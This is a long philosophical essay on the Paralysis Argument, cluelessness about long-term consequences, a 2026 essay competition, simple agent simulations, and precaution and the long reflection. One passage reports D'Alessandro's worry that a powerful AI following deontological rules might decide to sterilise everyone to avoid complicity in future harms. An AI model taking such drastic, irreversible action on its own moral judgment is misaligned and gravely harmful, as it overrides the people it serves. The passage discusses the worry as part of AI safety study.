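Another possibility is that every option counts equally as doing harm. Unruh thinks this would not help deontologists, since they would then have to minimise the harm they do, which could be extremely demanding. But we can minimise harm only if we can tell which option leads to less of it. If nobody can, the unforeseeable effects give no reason to prefer any option, and people can go back to judging acts by what they can foresee. This makes the objection stronger than MacAskill and Mogensen allow.

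### Equal risks

A better defence may rest on the driver's ignorance. As far as she can tell, her trip is as likely to prevent any particular person's early death as to cause it. The trip slightly improves her own prospects without worsening anyone else's, so nobody seems to have grounds for complaint before she sets out.

MacAskill and Mogensen respond with a case called Ambulance, which they adapt from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A town is thinking of buying an ambulance with an AI. If the ambulance can save more patients by running over a pedestrian, the AI will make it impossible to stop. Everyone in town is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a patient, so the ambulance improves everyone's chance of survival. Buying it still seems wrong, apparently for the same reason that driving on in Rescue is wrong. They conclude that an act can violate a constraint even if it makes nobody's prospects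 worse.

Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, defends a narrower doctrine of doing and allowing. If an act doesn't increase anyone's risk of suffering harm, as judged beforehand, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. Such acts belong in the row of the table where all harm counts double. Acting and doing nothing get the same score there, so the driver may go and buy her milk.

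Unruh's earlier thesis supports this with a story about a motorway bridge. If Ann puts a rock on the rail, where it will probably fall on the traffic, she endangers the drivers below. Now suppose a rock is already there and she swaps it for an identical one. The new rock will probably fall at a different moment and hit a different car, so she may cause someone's death. But the drivers were in just as much danger before she touched anything. Unruh thinks everyday acts are like swapping the rocks.

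She answers the Ambulance case by considering each kind of harm separately. A company shouldn't sell a product that raises the risk of one cancer, even if it lowers the risk of another by just as much. Similarly, the ambulance makes people more likely to die under its wheels and less likely to die for lack of treatment. A trip to the supermarket, by contrast, is as likely to prevent any given kind of distant harm as to cause it.

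The driver still knows that her trip will probably kill somebody. Unruh compares her to an officer running an emergency vaccination programme, who can use vials from either of two stores. The same share of vials in each store is contaminated and will cause the disease. Switching to the second store would save some paperwork, but different people would almost certainly fall ill. The switch seems permissible, because nobody's risk has changed. The people who fall ill may deserve compensation, but that doesn't mean the officer was wrong to switch.

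In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro calls this the correct response to the Paralysis Argument. It explains how the driver differs from someone who poisons a well, but two of MacAskill and Mogensen's cases pose problems for it.

In one case, the Dice of Fortuna, a roll of the dice either kills someone or saves someone. If the odds are even and the people killed and saved come from the same crowd, rolling leaves everyone's overall risk of death unchanged, yet it seems wrong. Unruh could say that rolling adds one kind of danger, death by dice, and reduces others. It is hard to say what counts as a kind, though. If all early deaths are of one kind, the dice and the ambulance become acceptable, but if we distinguish deaths finely enough, the shopping trip becomes unacceptable, because it raises the risk of death at the hands of people who exist only because of that trip.

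Arms Trader is harder still, because the dictator will buy the same weapons elsewhere if the trader refuses, which means the sale increases nobody's risk. Unruh discusses a similar case, in which someone else will shoot the victim if you don't, and suggests that we can never be quite sure the victim would have died anyway. This is the best reply available, and it may explain part of our reaction. But selling the weapons would seem wrong even if we were sure the dictator would get them anyway, so deontologists probably need a further principle, perhaps one against knowingly taking part in murder.

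### Whether the argument would also forbid having children

*Deontology the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* raises another objection to the argument. An act that changes who is born brings about whole lives, with their pleasures as well as their pains. The harm-benefit asymmetry forbids such an act only if it is so strong that the pleasures fail to make up for the pains. But an asymmetry that strong would also forbid having children, since parents cause the same unpredictable mixture of good and harm. Some philosophers, notably David Benatar, do think having children is wrong. Most deontologists have thought about the question and disagree, so they can reject the Paralysis Argument too.

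This works if an act is permissible whenever its benefits are large enough compared with its harms. But MacAskill and Mogensen compare acting with staying still, and children will be born in either case. Suppose the lives that follow contain 10,000 units of good and 1,000 of harm, whatever you do. If harm you cause by acting counts double, acting scores 10,000 − 2,000 = 8,000 and staying still scores 10,000 − 1,000 = 9,000. Staying still scores 1,000 higher however good the lives are.

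The essay also has an example that supports Unruh. Eric is driving to a bank he intends to rob, and you cut him off in traffic without knowing his plans. You delay the robbery by a few minutes, and it goes somewhat differently. In a sense you caused that robbery, but you didn't harm its victims.

People who accept both asymmetries and want to avoid doing harm may still not choose to do nothing, because minimising the harm they will ever do can require drastic action now. D'Alessandro, who is mainly interested in the safety of AI systems that follow deontological rules, worries that a powerful system might expect humans to use it to create vast numbers of new beings, and might regard its own part in this as a terrible wrong. It could decide to sterilise everyone to prevent that.

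### Living for posterity

MacAskill and Mogensen prefer a different reply. The Paralysis Argument compares small, foreseeable benefits, like a carton of milk, with enormous unforeseeable harms. Someone who works to prevent an engineered pandemic is trying to produce a benefit that is also enormous. Southan explains that this justifies acting if two further claims are true: sufficiently large benefits can justify doing harm, and working to improve the long-run future is the only reliable way to produce benefits that large.

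In the earlier example, harm done counted double and an act caused 1,000 deaths. The act would have to prevent more than 1,500 deaths to do better than staying still. At exactly 1,500, acting scores −2,000 + 1,500 = −500, and staying still scores 1,000 − 1,500 = −500.

This way of escaping paralysis permits only acts that serve the long-run future. MacAskill and Mogensen write that "your every motion must be at the service of posterity". Many people reject consequentialism because they find it too demanding, and this would be about as demanding. That doesn't trouble MacAskill and Mogensen, who never found the objection strong. Unruh thinks deontologists can keep the objection. In her view, knowing that our acts will shape the future should encourage us to build institutions that reduce harm, but our duties to do so are limited.

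The escape probably doesn't work even for someone willing to live this way. MacAskill and Mogensen cite Bostrom's estimate that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, which implies about 10¹⁶ future people. But whoever reduces the risk also changes who those people are, and so causes some of the harm they suffer. If one in a million of them dies early because of this, that is ten billion deaths. Even if the same act prevents ten billion other deaths, causing a death counts twice as much as preventing one, and the 100 million lives gained are far too few to make up the difference.

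The escape would work if the unforeseen deaths numbered only in the thousands or millions, the figures MacAskill and Mogensen mention. But they also say the number keeps growing over time, and they give no reason why it would stop at millions.

The EA Forum essay also argues that whatever makes humanity more likely to survive makes astronomical suffering more likely. If the reasons against harm are as strong as the Paralysis Argument requires, even a small increase in that risk might be impermissible. The essay concludes that a deontologist who accepts the argument should avoid prolonging the future no matter what. One reader asked whether such a person could instead work to reduce the risk of vast suffering. That would still be a way of improving the long-run future, and it avoids this particular objection.

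Either kind of work helps only if people can tell which acts make the far future better. A pandemic researcher who can't tell is in the same position as the driver. Her work will cause many deaths and prevent many others, and she has no grounds to expect that it will do more good than harm in the long run. If she keeps both asymmetries and rejects Unruh's reply, she has to stay still after all. A consequentialist in her position would have no reason to stay still, but also no reason to do the research for the sake of the far future.

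## Whether we can know which acts help

A pandemic researcher who hopes to improve the far future needs some reason to think her work will do more good than harm in the long run. James Lenman, the philosopher who told the story of Richard and Angie, argued in "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000) that we never have such a reason. Consequentialists judge an act by all its consequences, but we can foresee only a few of them, and the rest probably matter far more in total. So even if we know that an act will save a life today, we know almost nothing about whether its consequences will be good overall.

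### Effects that cancel and effects that don't

Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), agrees that we can't tell how things will actually turn out. Helping an old lady across the road can change who is born, just as driving out for milk can, and the people born as a result will do far more good or harm than the help did. The distant effects of an act therefore may not die away like ripples on a pond, though some philosophers have hoped they do.

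Greaves uses the theory of random walks to answer those who expect the good and bad effects to cancel. Suppose that each unforeseen effect adds or subtracts one unit of value, with equal probability and independently of the others. Some cancelling is almost certain, but the total tends to drift away from zero, and its average distance from zero after n effects is about √(2n/π). That is about 80 units for 10,000 effects and 800 for a million. If helping the old lady is worth one unit, the unforeseen effects will almost certainly swamp it. So we can never be much more than 50% confident that one act will turn out better than another.

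We can still compare expected values. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, an equally plausible story has him come to power because nobody helped her. If we give both stories the same probability, they cancel exactly, and we can decide by the foreseeable effects alone. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless. Simple cluelessness is also compatible with washing out, since an act can make a large actual difference that nobody had reason to expect in either direction.

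Lenman rejects this reply because it relies on the principle of indifference, by which we should give two possibilities equal probability if we have no more reason to believe one than the other. The principle contradicts itself if we apply it everywhere. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf. If we divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", red has a probability of one half, but if we divide them into ten different colours, it has a probability of one tenth. Greaves answers that this rules out only unrestricted use of the principle. The standard analysis of a medical trial starts from some version of the principle, so a person who rejected it altogether would have no grounds for following a doctor's advice.

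Her answer works for the old lady because the two stories are symmetrical. Many important choices lack this symmetry. In what Greaves calls complex cluelessness, we have some reason to think that one act's unforeseeable effects will tend to be better, some reason to think the same of the alternative, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

Greaves's example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bed nets. Charity evaluators rank it highly because it saves young children's lives. But a child who survives adds to the population and may later have children, and lower child mortality changes how many children families have. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad, and the effect on everyone else could be larger than the benefit to the child. Greaves also cites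 Emily Clough's worry that health services funded from abroad reduce the pressure on governments to provide their own. These arguments are too different from one another for us to simply declare the two sides equal.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

One way to represent this predicament is to use many probability functions instead of one, each assigning a probability to every possible outcome. Suppose a donor's evidence is compatible with a large set of these functions. Compared with keeping the money, donating has an expected value of −40 on the most pessimistic function and +60 on the most optimistic. If nothing in the evidence favours one function over the rest, the donor can't rank donating above or below keeping the money.

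The donor has no reason to give the two ends of this range equal weight, so the midpoint of +10 isn't her best estimate. The two options aren't tied either, because if they were exactly equal, an extra benefit of 5 would make donating better. Here it only moves the range to between −35 and +65, and the options remain incomparable.

A wide range of expected values doesn't always prevent comparison. Suppose one charity's expected value ranges from −40 to +60, depending on the probability function, and a second charity does 10 units better on every function. The second charity's range is then −30 to +70, which overlaps almost completely with the first's, yet the second charity is clearly better.

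Under the maximality rule, an act is permissible unless some other available act has a higher expected value on every probability function. The donor may therefore either donate or keep the money. Greaves thinks this fails to account for the donor's unease. Buridan's ass, which starved between two equally good bales of hay, could have picked either without worry, but the donor is uneasy because she doesn't know that her options are equally good. Greaves tentatively prefers a rule on which it is indeterminate whether each option is permissible.

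Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) applies the maximality rule to the choices of effective altruists, who try to use their time and money to do as much good as possible. Most of them would rather support the Against Malaria Foundation than the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. But the indirect effects of both donations are so large and obscure that a donor who cares about the far future may be permitted to choose either. Mogensen concludes that if we take the long view and admit how uncertain we are, no compelling decision theory supports effective altruists' usual priorities.

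Greaves herself isn't sure how serious the problem is. People face choices with the same structure when they pick a degree course, decide whether to have children or consider giving up caffeine. Someone who felt paralysed by every such choice would seem unwell, so donors who feel paralysed may be making a similar mistake.

### The unawareness argument

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argued in a 2025 series of essays that the problem is more fundamental than uncertainty about probabilities. He restated the argument in a June 2026 forum post, *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026), which has the same main title as Greaves's paper.

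By "unawareness" he means partly that we describe the outcomes we can think of too vaguely to say how good they are. For example, "misaligned AI takes over" covers an enormous variety of worlds. He also means that there are outcomes nobody has thought of. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the far future. Such people might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, and never thought of promoting science.

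The argument has three premises:

- The normative premise is that an impartial altruist needs more than a feeling that one act is better. She must in some sense expect that an idealised version of herself, who could add up all the possible consequences, would give that act the higher expected value.
- The conceptual premise is that if her understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, she has no grounds for any such expectation. She shouldn't invent a precise number, and she shouldn't force herself to make a best guess either.
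- The empirical premise is that our understanding really is that coarse for every pair of acts.

It follows that nobody has an impartial altruistic justification for preferring any act to any other.

This claim is about incomparability, so it doesn't favour inaction over action. If funding pandemic research is incomparable with not funding it, neither is better. DiGiovanni also doesn't think the argument makes every choice meaningless, because people can still have other reasons for what they do, such as honesty or compassion for someone in front of them.

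Much of DiGiovanni's evidence for the empirical premise comes from the history of large-scale attempts to do good. People have repeatedly discovered considerations that make a seemingly good project look bad. For instance, people who gave early warnings about dangerous AI may have inspired others to found the companies that build it. DiGiovanni infers that there are probably more such considerations to discover. He adds that those found so far may be a biased sample, since we tend to notice what interests us.

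### Trusting a best guess

Many people would reply that we should act on our best guess. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, accepts that the unknown consequences are unlikely to cancel out and probably matter more than those we can assess. He treats this as a sign that our probabilities are fragile, meaning that new information could easily change them, but thinks we can still use them. If our judgements about which act is better are even slightly more reliable than chance, following them does some good on average.

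Suppose a project will do either 1,000 units of good or 1,000 units of harm, and when we judge it to be good, we are right with probability q. Going ahead on that judgment has an expected value of 1,000q − 1,000(1 − q) = 1,000 × (2q − 1), which is +60 at q = 53% and −40 at q = 48%.

The dispute is therefore about whether q is above 50% when the consequences lie in the far future. Some evidence that it is comes from forecasters, who do better than chance over a few years. DiGiovanni replies that our intuitions about the far future may follow something other than the truth, and that nobody knows how to weigh this possibility against the forecasting record. If he is right, q could range from 48% to 53%, and the project's value could again be anywhere from −40 to +60. Only a systematic bias would push q below 50%, and his evidence for one is indirect. But there is no direct evidence that q is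 above 50% either, because nobody has been able to check predictions about the far future.

DiGiovanni argued, below the announcement of an essay competition on the argument (Tremlett and Aldred 2026, *Announcing*), that anyone who settles on a precise probability is choosing one number over many others for no reason. A reader replied that every belief is ultimately arbitrary, and that we don't usually treat this as an insurmountable problem. The ends of a range are somewhat arbitrary too, but getting them slightly wrong matters less. If −40 should really be −45, the donor still can't rank her options, but if a precise guess of +2 should really be −3, she gets the wrong answer.

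A related worry is that the argument would make us clueless about everything. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026) compares it to radical scepticism, which would leave us with almost no beliefs if we had to refute it before believing anything. DiGiovanni thinks the argument doesn't apply to ordinary decisions, because we understand the mechanisms involved or have often succeeded in similar cases. We have neither advantage when we try to improve the whole future. This distinction is reasonable, though many decisions, such as whether a country should go to war, are borderline cases.

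Other replies concern how a clueless person should choose. One is that no two options can be incomparable, because we always have to do something. But having to choose doesn't give us a reason to prefer one option to another.

Another objection is that incomparability can cost money. Suppose a donor owns A, which she finds incomparable with B. She may swap A for B, and then swap B for a version of A that is worth a dollar less, since a dollar is too little to make A and B comparable. Each swap was permissible, but she has lost a dollar for nothing. DiGiovanni points out that this "money pump" works only if she must ignore her past choices when she makes the next one. She could remember that she used to own A and refuse the second swap. That seems a good answer to the money pump, but it doesn't tell her whether A or B is better for the world.

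David Thorstad and Mogensen have suggested that people who are clueless about the long-term effects of their acts could rely on rules of thumb. A business can sensibly repeat whatever worked last year, because it can count its successes. DiGiovanni argues that to use a rule of thumb for effects a thousand years away, we would need some reason to think it leads to good results over that period, and we lack that kind of knowledge.

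### Assuming that the unknowns cancel

Perhaps we can give all the consequences we haven't thought of an expected value of zero, since we don't know whether they are good or bad on balance. DiGiovanni objects that this symmetry between good and bad breaks as soon as we discover a new consideration, because we also learn something about those still undiscovered.

Discovering a harm doesn't by itself show that we were wrong to estimate the net value of unforeseen effects at zero. When we bet a pound on a fair coin toss, our expected winnings are zero, even though we know we will win or lose a pound. But if seven of the last ten discoveries about some kind of charity work have been unwelcome, it would be odd to subtract those seven and then assume that the remaining surprises balance. We should probably expect more bad news, though we can't tell how much. So it is safe to assume that effects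 cancel when each has an equally likely opposite, but much less safe for projects with a history of surprises.

### Setting the unknown effects aside

Common sense suggests instead that if we know bed nets save children and have no idea what else they do, we should save the children. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) turn this thought into a theory in *Bracketing Cluelessness*. They argue that effects we are clueless about shouldn't override the reasons that the other effects give us. They don't assume that the unknown effects add up to zero.

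Bracketing comes in two versions. In bottom-up bracketing, we consider each person separately, set aside everyone for whom we can't say which act is better, and decide on behalf of the rest. In top-down bracketing, we find the largest groups of people for whom we can compare the acts' total effects, and decide on behalf of those groups.

The two can disagree. Let X be a proposition whose probability could be anything from 1% to 99%, and suppose an act has these effects on three people, compared with refraining:

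| | If X is true | If X is false |
|---|---|---|
| Amy | −1 | −1 |
| Ben | +10 | −5 |
| Cat | −5 | +10 |
| Total | +4 | +4 |

Ben and Cat might each gain or lose in expectation, so bottom-up bracketing sets them both aside. That leaves only Amy, whom the act makes worse off, so under this method we should refrain. Yet the act makes the three of them 4 units better off in total whether or not X is true. Top-down bracketing avoids this result because we can compare the totals for all three people.

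Both versions of bracketing can rank A above B, B above C and C above A, though Kollin and colleagues describe a way to stop anyone from exploiting such a cycle. Top-down bracketing can also fail to give an answer. For example, a campaign might spare farmed animals from suffering but free land for wild animals, whose lives may be bad. If we can't compare the total effects, the campaign may be better for one large group that includes the farmed animals but worse for another that includes the wild animals.

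*The Cluelessness Horizon Argument* (2026) defends a similar idea without a formal rule for dividing up the effects. Consequences beyond a "horizon" still matter, but they can't give us usable reasons, so we should base our decisions on the consequences we can assess. A consequence is beyond the horizon if we can't give it a meaningful probability. This test is less arbitrary than picking a convenient group of beneficiaries, but people who disagree about whether they are clueless will also disagree about where the horizon lies.

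Bracketing preserves the case for altruism partly by setting aside the far future. Kollin and colleagues think it favours work with near-term benefits over longtermist work. Someone who brackets can confidently buy bed nets, but can no longer cite trillions of future lives as a reason to steer civilisation or to hold it back.

### The 2026 competition

In June 2026, Tremlett and Aldred announced a competition inviting people to refute DiGiovanni's argument or to say what an altruist who accepts it should do. It offered up to $50,000 for an entry good enough to change the debate. By August it had received 76 essays.

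Elliott Thornley's *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (2026), which won first prize, again uses a proposition X whose probability could be anywhere from below 1% to above 99%. You can bet on X and save 100 lives if it is true, bet against X and save 100 lives if it is false, or save one life for certain. Neither bet is better than the certain option on every probability function, so by DiGiovanni's standard you can't prefer either bet to it. But no probability function makes saving one life the best of the three options, and choosing it seems wrong.

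You could also toss a fair coin to decide which bet to take. If the probability of X is p, the expected number of lives saved is ½ × 100p + ½ × 100(1 − p) = 50, whatever p is. The coin toss is therefore better than saving one life for certain on every probability function, so by DiGiovanni's own standard you should prefer it. Thornley uses a general version of this result. Under standard assumptions, if an act isn't best on any probability function, some random mixture of other acts is better on all of them.

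Splitting resources can work in the same way. Suppose one project is worth +60 if X is true and −40 if it is false, while another is worth −40 if X is true and +60 if it is false. Neither alone is clearly better than doing nothing. But if value rises in proportion to spending, giving half the money to each is worth +10 whether or not X is true. This is an exception to cluelessness, but a donor can use it only if she already understands the two projects well enough to know that they depend on X in opposite ways.

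Acts that the general result rules out are harder to find. Thornley proposed comparing an act with very similar ones. It is hard to believe that reflection could show a $5 donation to the Make-A-Wish Foundation to be better than donations of both $4.99 and $5.01, so he inferred that $5 is never the best amount. A reader pointed out that $5 might be exactly as good as the other two amounts, in which case neither is better than it. Thornley conceded that the test fails and instead asked directly whether reflection could ever make the act look best, which is much harder to answer.

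His positive advice is to choose an act that is uniquely best on at least one reasonable probability function. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, called this very thin support, because the same act may look terrible on another function. The advice also doesn't rule out inaction, since doing nothing is best on a function where every available project does harm.

Magnus Vinding shared second place for *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*. He objects that under the maximality rule, a single contrary probability function can turn a clear preference into incomparability, even if thousands of others rank the same act higher. He suggests measuring how strongly the evidence favours an act. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. For the donor whose range runs from −40 to +60, the score is 10/50 = 0.2 in favour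 of donating. The score exceeds 1 only when the ranges don't overlap.

Clifton doubts that anyone can set the ends of the ranges well enough to use such a formula. If the pessimistic end were −70 instead of −40, the midpoint would fall to −5 and the score to about −0.08, which favours keeping the money. The proposal may still be useful where people broadly agree on what the most pessimistic reasonable view is.

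The other second prize went to a defence of bottom-up bracketing by a forum user called Impartial Partially, who argues mainly that altruistic reasons come from individual people. In the case of Amy, Ben and Cat, only Amy has a definite complaint, so the total shouldn't override it. DiGiovanni, who was also a judge, found bottom-up bracketing more plausible after reading the essay but doubted that it would give much guidance, since even bed nets probably help some people in the far future and harm others.

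The judges saw promise in the winning essays but hadn't significantly changed their minds, and they didn't award the large prize (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). This is weak evidence that the argument is sound, because all three judges had already written in defence of cluelessness or about how to live with it. Mogensen did so in *Maximal Cluelessness*, Clifton in the paper on bracketing, and DiGiovanni in the argument being challenged.

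### A simulation of clueless agents

In *The Learning Trap*, an entry that didn't reach the shortlist, dan.pandori (2026) tried to settle part of the dispute by experiment, using three models of agents who don't know what their acts will do. The AI model Claude Fable 5 wrote the essay and the code, and dan.pandori chose the approach, reproduced the results and endorsed the argument.

In the first model, an agent can try any of ten projects or take a safe option worth zero. About half the projects are harmful. Each time the agent tries one, it gets noisy feedback about how good that project is. The model compares three kinds of agent over 500 steps, in 300 runs:

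- A precise agent starts with a single set of probabilities and updates it. It earned about 661 units on average.
- A free-picking agent has a wide range for each project and chooses at random among the options it can't rule out. It earned about 670, which is statistically indistinguishable from 661.
- A defaulting agent has the same ranges but tries a project only if even its most pessimistic estimate is above zero. It earned nothing and never acted once.

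The free-picking agent began with eleven options it couldn't rule out and ended with one. The defaulting agent learned nothing, because its ranges could narrow only if it acted. This result follows directly from how the simulation was set up, but it illustrates how doing nothing because of ignorance can make the ignorance permanent.

The second model removes the feedback. An agent chooses once between two acts with equal and opposite values, and never sees the result. Over 200,000 trials, acting on a best guess averaged 0.001 units, with a standard error of 0.002, and tossing a coin averaged the same. The model's guesses were designed to have no connection with the truth, so this result doesn't refute Lewis, who thinks our guesses have a slight connection with it.

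In the third model, an agent can stay in a familiar domain that yields 1 unit per step, or enter an unfamiliar one. With probability p, the new domain yields 2 units per step. Otherwise, entering it does 50 units of harm once, and the agent returns to the familiar domain. Over T steps, exploring gains about T if it succeeds and loses about 50 if it fails, so it is worthwhile if p exceeds roughly 50/(T + 50). The exact threshold is 84% for 10 steps, 34% for 100 and 9% for 500. If the agent knows only that p lies between 15% and 90%, exploring for 500 steps is better than staying, whatever the value of p in that range. dan.pandori concludes that we can compare long-term policies even when we can't compare single acts.

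That conclusion depends on how large the harm is and how long the agent has. If the harm were 500 units, the threshold for 500 steps would be about 50%, and the agent would be clueless again. With p at 15%, it would need more than 2,800 steps to justify exploring. In a reply to the essay, DiGiovanni objects that we don't know how long we have. He also points out that learning some new considerations is much easier than learning all those that could reverse our verdict, whereas in the model one visit reveals everything. The agent in the model can also always retreat, which someone who has helped cause extinction or lock-in can't do.

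DiGiovanni also objects that he never recommended inaction, so the defaulting agent doesn't represent his view. dan.pandori accepted this, but still thinks acting is usually better because it produces evidence. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* (2026) makes the related point that it is hard to believe we can't justify even basic learning. That is a good reason to suspect the empirical premise is too sweeping, although knowledge can also help people do harm.

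### Whether restraint escapes the problem

All three models make abstaining look safer than it is, because the agent knows exactly what it will get by staying at home. In the real world, staying at home also changes who is born and what they do, and a government that declines to act leaves the future to whoever acts instead. If acting is worth between −40 and +60 compared with refraining, then refraining is worth between −60 and +40 compared with acting, so the range of uncertainty is equally wide for both.

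Ignorance of consequences therefore can't justify inaction without a moral premise like those behind the Paralysis Argument.

Restraint in the wider sense faces the same difficulty. Slowing a technology may prevent a disaster, or it may delay a cure or hand power to somebody worse. *The Cluelessness Horizon Argument* notes that if we can justify calling inaction safer in a particular case, we aren't completely clueless about that case. The same is true if we have good evidence that a particular attempt at steering will help.

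Restraint is not generally exempt from the need to know which acts help, though it may need different knowledge. Steering requires knowing something about which outcome is better. Someone who saves resources and waits to learn can know less about that, but has to expect that waiting won't do more harm than good and that somebody will use the time well. Malaysia's proposal to renew the nuclear treaty every 25 years, for example, was partly a bet on what the delegates of 2020 would do.

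## Precaution and keeping options open

People who favour restraint can accept that we know little about which acts will improve the far future. They argue that some mistakes are much harder to correct than others. A society that regrets holding back from a great project can usually still begin it, but if it does something irreversible, it and everyone who comes afterwards have to live with the result.

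### Giving the bad prognosis priority

The philosopher Hans Jonas developed this argument in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979. He thought modern technology had made old habits of judgement unsafe, because it changes the whole world and the past is a poor guide to its results. He argued that if a technology might bring either great benefits or disaster, and we can't tell which, we should give the bad prognosis priority, even when disaster is less likely.

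*Technology Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes Jonas's firmest rule, that nobody may ever gamble with the "existence or essence of man as a whole". He aimed it at people who want to improve the human lot whatever the consequences. Since humanity can do without such improvements, they don't justify risking a destruction it can't recover from. Jonas also recommended a "heuristics of fear", which means imagining what we could lose to discover what we value.

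Governments have adopted a related idea, the precautionary principle. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, traces it to German environmental policy in the 1970s and reports that versions of it appear in at least 14 international documents. The wordings differ greatly in strength:

- Under the United Nations' World Charter for Nature (1982), an activity should not go ahead if people don't fully understand its possible harms.
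- Under the Rio Declaration (1992), if there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection.
- Under the Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, anyone who proposes a risky activity has to bear the burden of proof.

The Rio wording is modest, since it only removes one excuse for doing nothing. The World Charter wording would rule out almost any activity, because nobody fully understands the possible harms of even something as ordinary as driving to the supermarket.

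### Risks on both sides

Sunstein objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle lead "in no direction at all". Keeping a new drug off the market protects some patients from side effects but leaves others without treatment. Closing nuclear power stations removes one danger but may mean burning more coal. Because every option creates some risk, a rule against creating risks forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between, whereas MacAskill and Mogensen's Paralysis Argument still allows inaction.

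Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems useful only because people overlook some of the risks. Most people dislike losing something more than they like gaining it, so they guard against losing what they have and forget the benefits they are missing. Many also assume that nature is benign and that danger comes from human interference. And people worry more about risks that come easily to mind, which is why air crashes get far more attention than heat waves.

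He accepts that a small chance of disaster can justify expensive protection, much as it can justify buying insurance. He also cites case studies of governments that reacted too slowly to real dangers such as asbestos. His objection is therefore compatible with a narrower rule that applies only to irreversible catastrophes. Such a rule works well if one option could end civilisation and the other merely costs money, but it can't guide the choice if both could end civilisation.

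In a 2006 paper, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test, a way to detect an irrational attachment to the present. If someone thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity, we should ask whether it would also be bad to reduce it. If they say yes, they must believe that the present level is close to the best one, and they should explain why. For example, people who object to raising human intelligence seldom want to lower it. They may have a good reason for preferring the present level, such as the risks of any change, but they can't justify their preference just by saying that it is the present level.

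The test also applies to the pace of technological progress. Someone who opposes speeding it up should say whether slowing it down would be an improvement. If it wouldn't be, they need to explain why a pace nobody chose is about right.

### Deliberately having less technology

The philosopher Rupert Read passes the reversal test easily, because he thinks humanity might be better off with less technology than it has now. In *Is "longtermism" the cure or the sickness?*, he wants people to plan for the seventh generation and the seven-hundred-and-seventy-seventh. But he thinks the longtermist movement relies on more technology and growth to solve problems that technology and growth have caused. He regards ecological catastrophe as the existential threat we can already see, and suggests that the wisest response may be "the deliberate reduction of our techno-power". He imagines a future of local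 economies and small farms, in which people decide democratically which technologies to develop.

This is a serious suggestion, since a society that couldn't make nuclear weapons or engineered viruses would be safe from both. But it would also be less able to deflect an asteroid or produce a vaccine. To get there, people would have to dismantle industries all over the world and prevent anyone from rebuilding them, because a country that kept its factories could dominate those that had given theirs up. Read objects to surveillance states, but it is hard to see how the world could enforce such a change without a good deal of surveillance.

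His proposal is also closer to steering than to keeping options open, because he has a particular kind of society in mind and judges it better than the alternatives. Someone who doesn't share that judgement needs a different reason for restraint.

### What waiting is worth

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave an argument for keeping options open. They considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how valuable it will be in its wild state. An irreversible decision destroys the chance to use what we learn later, and a simple comparison of expected benefits leaves out this loss. The value of keeping that chance is a kind of option value.

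Suppose an irreversible act has a 60% chance of being worth 100 and a 40% chance of being worth −100. Its expected value is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20, so it looks better than doing nothing. But suppose we could wait and find out whether the act is good, and waiting would lose 10 in value either way. We would then go ahead only if the act was good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 − 10 = 50.

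Waiting can be the best choice even for someone without precise probabilities. If *p* is the chance that the act is good, acting now is worth 200*p* − 100, never acting is worth 0, and waiting is worth 100*p* − 10. Waiting beats both alternatives for every *p* between 10% and 90%, so a donor in this example could be sure that she should wait even if she couldn't say whether the act was good on balance.

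The result depends on several assumptions, each of which can fail. One is that the act is irreversible. If we could undo it easily, we could try it now and reverse it if it went badly.

Another assumption is that we learn something by waiting. Suppose the study we are waiting for gives the right answer with probability *a*, whether the act is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 60*a* − 40(1 − *a*) − 10 = 100*a* − 50. Acting at once is worth 20, so waiting is better only if the study is right more than 70% of the time.

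The example also assumes that the opportunity will still be there after we wait. Let *q* be the chance that we lose it while we wait and end up with nothing. Waiting is then worth 60(1 − *q*) − 10, which falls to 20 when *q* is 50%. But sometimes a delay lets somebody else impose the bad outcome, worth −100. If *q* is instead the chance of that, waiting is worth 60(1 − *q*) − 100*q* − 10 = 50 − 160*q*, and it is no longer better than acting now once *q* reaches about 19%. So the case for restraint is much weaker when less careful people are ready to act.

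### The long reflection

The most ambitious proposal for keeping options open is the long reflection, which Ord and MacAskill have promoted. In Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), humanity must first escape the present period of danger, then take a long time to work out what is valuable, and only afterwards try to achieve it. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects early descriptions of the idea. In one interview, MacAskill imagines ten billion people debating the question for 10,000 years, after reducing the risk of extinction to almost zero and before settling the stars.

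MacAskill's main reason is that even thoughtful people make terrible moral mistakes. Aristotle cared deeply about ethics and still defended slavery. We are probably making equally serious mistakes, and we could spread them across the galaxy. MacAskill would welcome moral arguments from AI systems, but he thinks it would be reckless to tell these systems to work out what is right and then do it.

A delay of 10,000 years is only 0.001% of a billion years. The same share of an 80-year life is about seven hours, a short time to spend choosing a career. If civilisation would otherwise produce equal value in each of those billion years, the delay reduces the total value by at most 0.001%.

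The risks humanity faces during the delay matter far more than its length. If staying on one planet carries a one-in-a-million annual risk of a disaster that settling space would have prevented, then 10,000 years of delay adds up to a 1% chance of losing everything. That is a thousand times worse than the lost time. This is why MacAskill says humanity must make itself safe first.

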